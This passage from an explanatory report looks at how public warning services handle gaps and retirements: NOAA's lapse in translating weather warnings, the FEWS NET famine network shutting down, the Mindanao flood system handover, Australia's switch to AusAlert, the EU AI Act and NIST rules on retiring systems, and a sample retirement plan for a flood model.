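Flash floods hit parts of Louisiana during the gap, but nobody seems to have counted the people who missed a warning because it wasn't translated. Almost 69 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, according to Spider's Web's *Najciekawsze zastosowanie AI w pogodzie. Nie ma nic wspólnego z prognozami* (2026). The number at risk is much smaller, since many of them read English well, though some people who manage everyday English would struggle with a warning under stress.

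The agency had no good fallback. Spider's Web reports that translating one product by hand could take up to an hour, compared with five to seven minutes for some products with the AI system. A tornado may have passed before a manual translation was finished. Bilingual forecasters had often done this work, and they are busiest during severe weather.

A short extension would have been cheap, at about $97,000 a month if the translation contract's price is spread evenly. NOAA already pays to cover gaps in other services. PlanetiQ (2026), a satellite company, announced a 74-day, $2.73 million contract to supply NOAA with weather data between the end of one purchasing programme and the start of the next.

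The weather service could also protect itself against losing its supplier. Lilt's models learn from corrections by professional translators and bilingual meteorologists. If the contract gives the agency a copy of those corrections, another company can start from them. The agency could also store approved translations of its most urgent messages, with blanks for the place and time, and use them without a supplier. The agency was still working with Lilt in June 2026, so it risks losing the supplier every spring unless the terms have changed.

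### When funding stops: the famine warning network

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) stopped more abruptly. The US government launched it in 1985 after famine in Ethiopia. It combines weather data, crop reports, and information on trade and migration to forecast where hunger will occur, according to Michigan Public (2025). FEWS NET is mainly a network of analysts and data, not an AI system.

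On 27 January 2025, Chemonics International, which manages the famine early warning network, received a stop-work order from the US aid agency USAID. The website went offline two days later (Eco-Business, *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*). The data warehouse also went offline (Chase-Lubitz, 2025, *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*), so aid workers lost access to old records as well as new forecasts. The US Geological Survey put up an interim site, but its manager called it "in no way a replacement".

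FEWS NET returned that summer. In its relaunch statement, the network described a "brief pause" and promised full coverage "in the coming months". But it had published only one report since January, compared with dozens a year previously, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*. The State Department was also about to take over management, so the staff had to restart the service and prepare to transfer it at the same time.

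While FEWS NET was offline, aid agencies still had the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a UN-led system. But in February the famine researcher Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that getting aid to the right places depended on a network like FEWS NET. When the network resumed, it reported continuing starvation in Sudan and renewed starvation in Gaza, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Famine Early Warning System is Back Online. Its Warnings Are Dire*. We can't tell how much harm the missing reports caused, because the freeze that stopped them also disrupted the aid they were meant to guide.

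Translated tornado warnings and FEWS NET's famine reports each depended on a single funder that could stop the service, and users had no time to arrange an alternative. A translated tornado warning is useless if it arrives minutes late, while a gap in famine reporting does harm over months. An independent institution with a read-only copy of FEWS NET's archive could at least have kept the past data available.

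### Handing a warning system to 12 local governments

Aid projects usually have a planned end, which leaves time to find a new owner. People in Need, a Czech aid organization, spent 18 months on a flood warning project called STREAM-EWS on the Philippine island of Mindanao. It handed the system to 12 local governments at a meeting on 25–27 March 2025, according to its *Wrapping up Early Warning System project in Mindanao* (2025). The local governments signed an agreement to sustain the system, their staff practised using it to monitor and report hazards, and local leaders planned how to fit it into their disaster work. A phone company advised on connected sensors and text messages. The account does not mention AI.

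These were sensible preparations, but People in Need published its account on 4 April 2025, about a week after the handover. The account is evidence that the transfer took place, but it came too early to show whether the system kept working. No independent assessment of the system's later performance seems to be available, so the project doesn't yet prove that such transfers last.

Staff turnover alone could cause a transfer to fail. Suppose 12 governments take over a system, each with one trained operator who has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, and operators leave independently of each other. The chance that all 12 remain after a year is 0.9¹², or 28%. With two operators per government, the chance that every government keeps at least one is 0.99¹², or 89%. Sensors also break, and text message warnings need continued funding.

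A donor could reserve a small part of the budget for a visit after the first flood season. The visitors would count the sensors still sending data and ask each government to send a test message without help. The agreement should also name someone to call for repairs. People in Need reports that the local governments gained "exclusive rights" to operate the system. That puts authority in the right place, but it may leave nobody outside those governments who can restart the system if local staff cannot.

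### Replacing a working system: AusAlert

Australia is replacing its phone warning system in stages, though neither the old system nor the new one depends on AI. The old system, Emergency Alert, sends text messages and calls landlines. The new one, AusAlert, uses cell broadcast, which reaches compatible phones in a chosen area almost at once, even on busy networks, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's page *AusAlert*.

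The government first promised AusAlert by the end of 2024, SBS reports, but the delay left no gap because Emergency Alert stayed in service. AusAlert went through trials in nine communities and then a national test on 27 July 2026, in which 94% of mobile cells broadcast the message, above the target, according to AusAlert (2026). The system went live on 1 October, and on 10 November the government listed it as operational in AusAlert's *News & updates* (2026). Each state and territory decides whether to use AusAlert, and some may run it alongside Emergency Alert until July 2027.

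The overlap matters because the new system does not reach some people the old one does. AusAlert needs an Apple device with iOS 26.4 or a phone with Android 12 or later, and sends messages only in English, according to The New Daily's *Fears cloud rollout of national emergency alerts* (2026). Queensland's emergency services minister asked how it would reach people who rely on landlines. For now, existing systems still send landline messages. In the 2019–20 bushfires, Emergency Alert made 493,000 landline calls and sent 4.2 million text messages, so about a tenth of its warnings went to landlines.

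Kristy McBain, the federal minister, replied that most phones would be up to date and that a siren could "move across language barriers". Everyone who hears a siren can tell that something is wrong, but not whether to go upstairs or leave the valley. The siren can also endanger someone hiding a phone from an abusive partner, since a critical alert sounds even on a silenced phone.

Daswin de Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, pointed out in the Wangaratta Chronicle's *AusAlert now part of nation's emergency plan* that the 94% figure doesn't show how many people received, understood or acted on the message. The old system's remaining value is also invisible in any single percentage. In an invented district of 1,000 households, the two systems might overlap like this:

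| Households reached by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both systems | 720 |
| The new system only | 180 |
| The old system only | 80 |
| Neither | 20 |

The new system reaches 900 households and the old one 800, but 80 households get warnings only from the old one. Before switching it off, the authority needs to identify those households and give them another way to receive warnings.

While both systems are running, officers have to send, update and cancel every warning twice, and one system may show an old message after the other has changed. McBain denied that two systems would confuse people, who "want as much information as possible". That is fair as long as both systems give the same instruction, so an office should write each warning once and have software send the same CAP message to both.

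### When a system proves unfit

A system that is being replaced can run alongside its successor for months, but a dangerous one may have to be withdrawn immediately. Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the cause and notify the regulator.

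The Act defines two of these words narrowly. "Withdrawal" stops a system from reaching new customers, so a flood service that already had the model could keep using it. "Recall" means returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and of the two, only a recall would count as retirement at Millbrook.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't comply, the regulator can restrict or recall the system. The effect on public warnings may be small for some time, because the EU has postponed Article 20 and a model that only forecasts floods may not be high-risk, so few rules apply to it.

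Neither article requires anyone to supply a replacement, and fifteen working days is far too little time to buy and test another flood model. The same gap exists in the United States, where memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to "safely discontinue" AI that does not comply with it but lets them decide how.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives voluntary guidance on retiring AI systems in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Under Govern 1.7, organizations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and without creating new risks. Under Manage 2.4, they should assign responsibility for replacing or deactivating a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. Manage 4.1 includes decommissioning in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment. In the accompanying playbook, NIST warns against hasty deletion, because investigators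 may need the old model, and tells organizations to consider other systems that depend on the one being retired. NIST does not set a notice period or a test for the replacement, so a warning office has to add both.

The office also has to decide whether a poor system is better than none. The earlier comparison of a failing model with its fallbacks assumed that people behave the same way when no warning comes. In fact they may treat silence as a sign of safety. Suppose that without any warning system, 40% of residents leave when they see the river rising. With a system, 90% leave if it warns them, but only 10% leave if it stays silent. If the system catches a share *h* of floods, the average share of residents who leave during a flood is

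0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*) = 0.1 + 0.8*h*.

This is more than 40% only if the system catches more than 37.5% of floods.

| Situation | Residents who leave during a flood |
|---|---|
| The system catches 80% of floods | 74% |
| The system catches 25% of floods | 30% |
| No system, and residents know it | 40% |
| No system, but residents still expect warnings | 10% |

In this example, retiring the system that catches a quarter of floods puts people in greater danger unless they hear that it has been retired, in which case it helps them. The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores false alarms. An authority would need to find out how many of its own residents wait for an official warning, perhaps by surveying them after a flood. The Australian government already tells people not to wait for an AusAlert before they act.

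Even a system below the break-even point may be worth keeping in a smaller role. If Millbrook's model misses most floods on small streams but forecasts the main river well, the service can remove the streams from the model's coverage and tell the people who live beside them about the change. There seems to be no well-documented case of a warning authority permanently retiring an AI model because it was unfit, so advice on retiring a model this way rests mostly on reasoning and on other kinds of cases.

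### A retirement plan for Millbrook

Suppose Millbrook's contract for its flood model ends on 30 June, after the winter flood season, and a new supplier offers a better model. The service could write the following plan when it buys the first model, while it can still negotiate terms.

| Part of the plan | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Start planning 18 months before the contract ends, or at once if the model fails its annual test or a regulator orders a recall | An end date that arrives with nothing ready |
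| Decision-maker | The head of the flood service decides; the council must agree if any street would lose its warnings | A vendor or budget office ending a public service alone |
| Notice | The vendor gives 12 months' notice and offers monthly extensions at the existing price | A gap like the one in the US translations |
| Parallel running | Both models forecast for a full flood season, but only one drafts public messages | Untested replacements and conflicting warnings |
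| Replacement test | The new model replays past floods, and staff list every household that only the old system reaches | A good average that hides people left out |
| User notification | Letters, radio and a message through the old system give the date and the new source of warnings, in every language the old system used | Residents who wait for a system that no longer exists |
| Records | An archive outside the vendor keeps forecasts, approvals, messages and the model version for ten years | Lost evidence and lost data |
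| Data deletion | The service and the vendor delete phone locations and medical details, and the vendor confirms this in writing | New uses for emergency data |
| Revoked access | An administrator cancels the old model's credentials, then checks that a test message fails | A forgotten account that can still send alerts |

Staff should copy the records before anyone deletes data, and tell residents before the old system stops sending messages. In a planned retirement, the administrator cancels the system's credentials last, because it may have to send the message announcing its own retirement. In an emergency withdrawal, the administrator cancels them first, as in a handback, and the service explains the withdrawal through other channels.

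Running the old and new systems in parallel for a season can reveal a broken data feed or a confusing screen, but it can't show which model forecasts floods better. The river in the first section reached a worrying level only about three times a year, which is too few events for that comparison. Most of the evidence has to come from replaying past floods that the new model was not trained on.

The service should also keep a working copy of the old model, disconnected from the alert network, through the new model's first flood season. If the new model fails in November, staff can then run the old one and send its warnings themselves. The original contract needs a clause allowing this, because Millbrook may otherwise have no right to use the software after 30 June.
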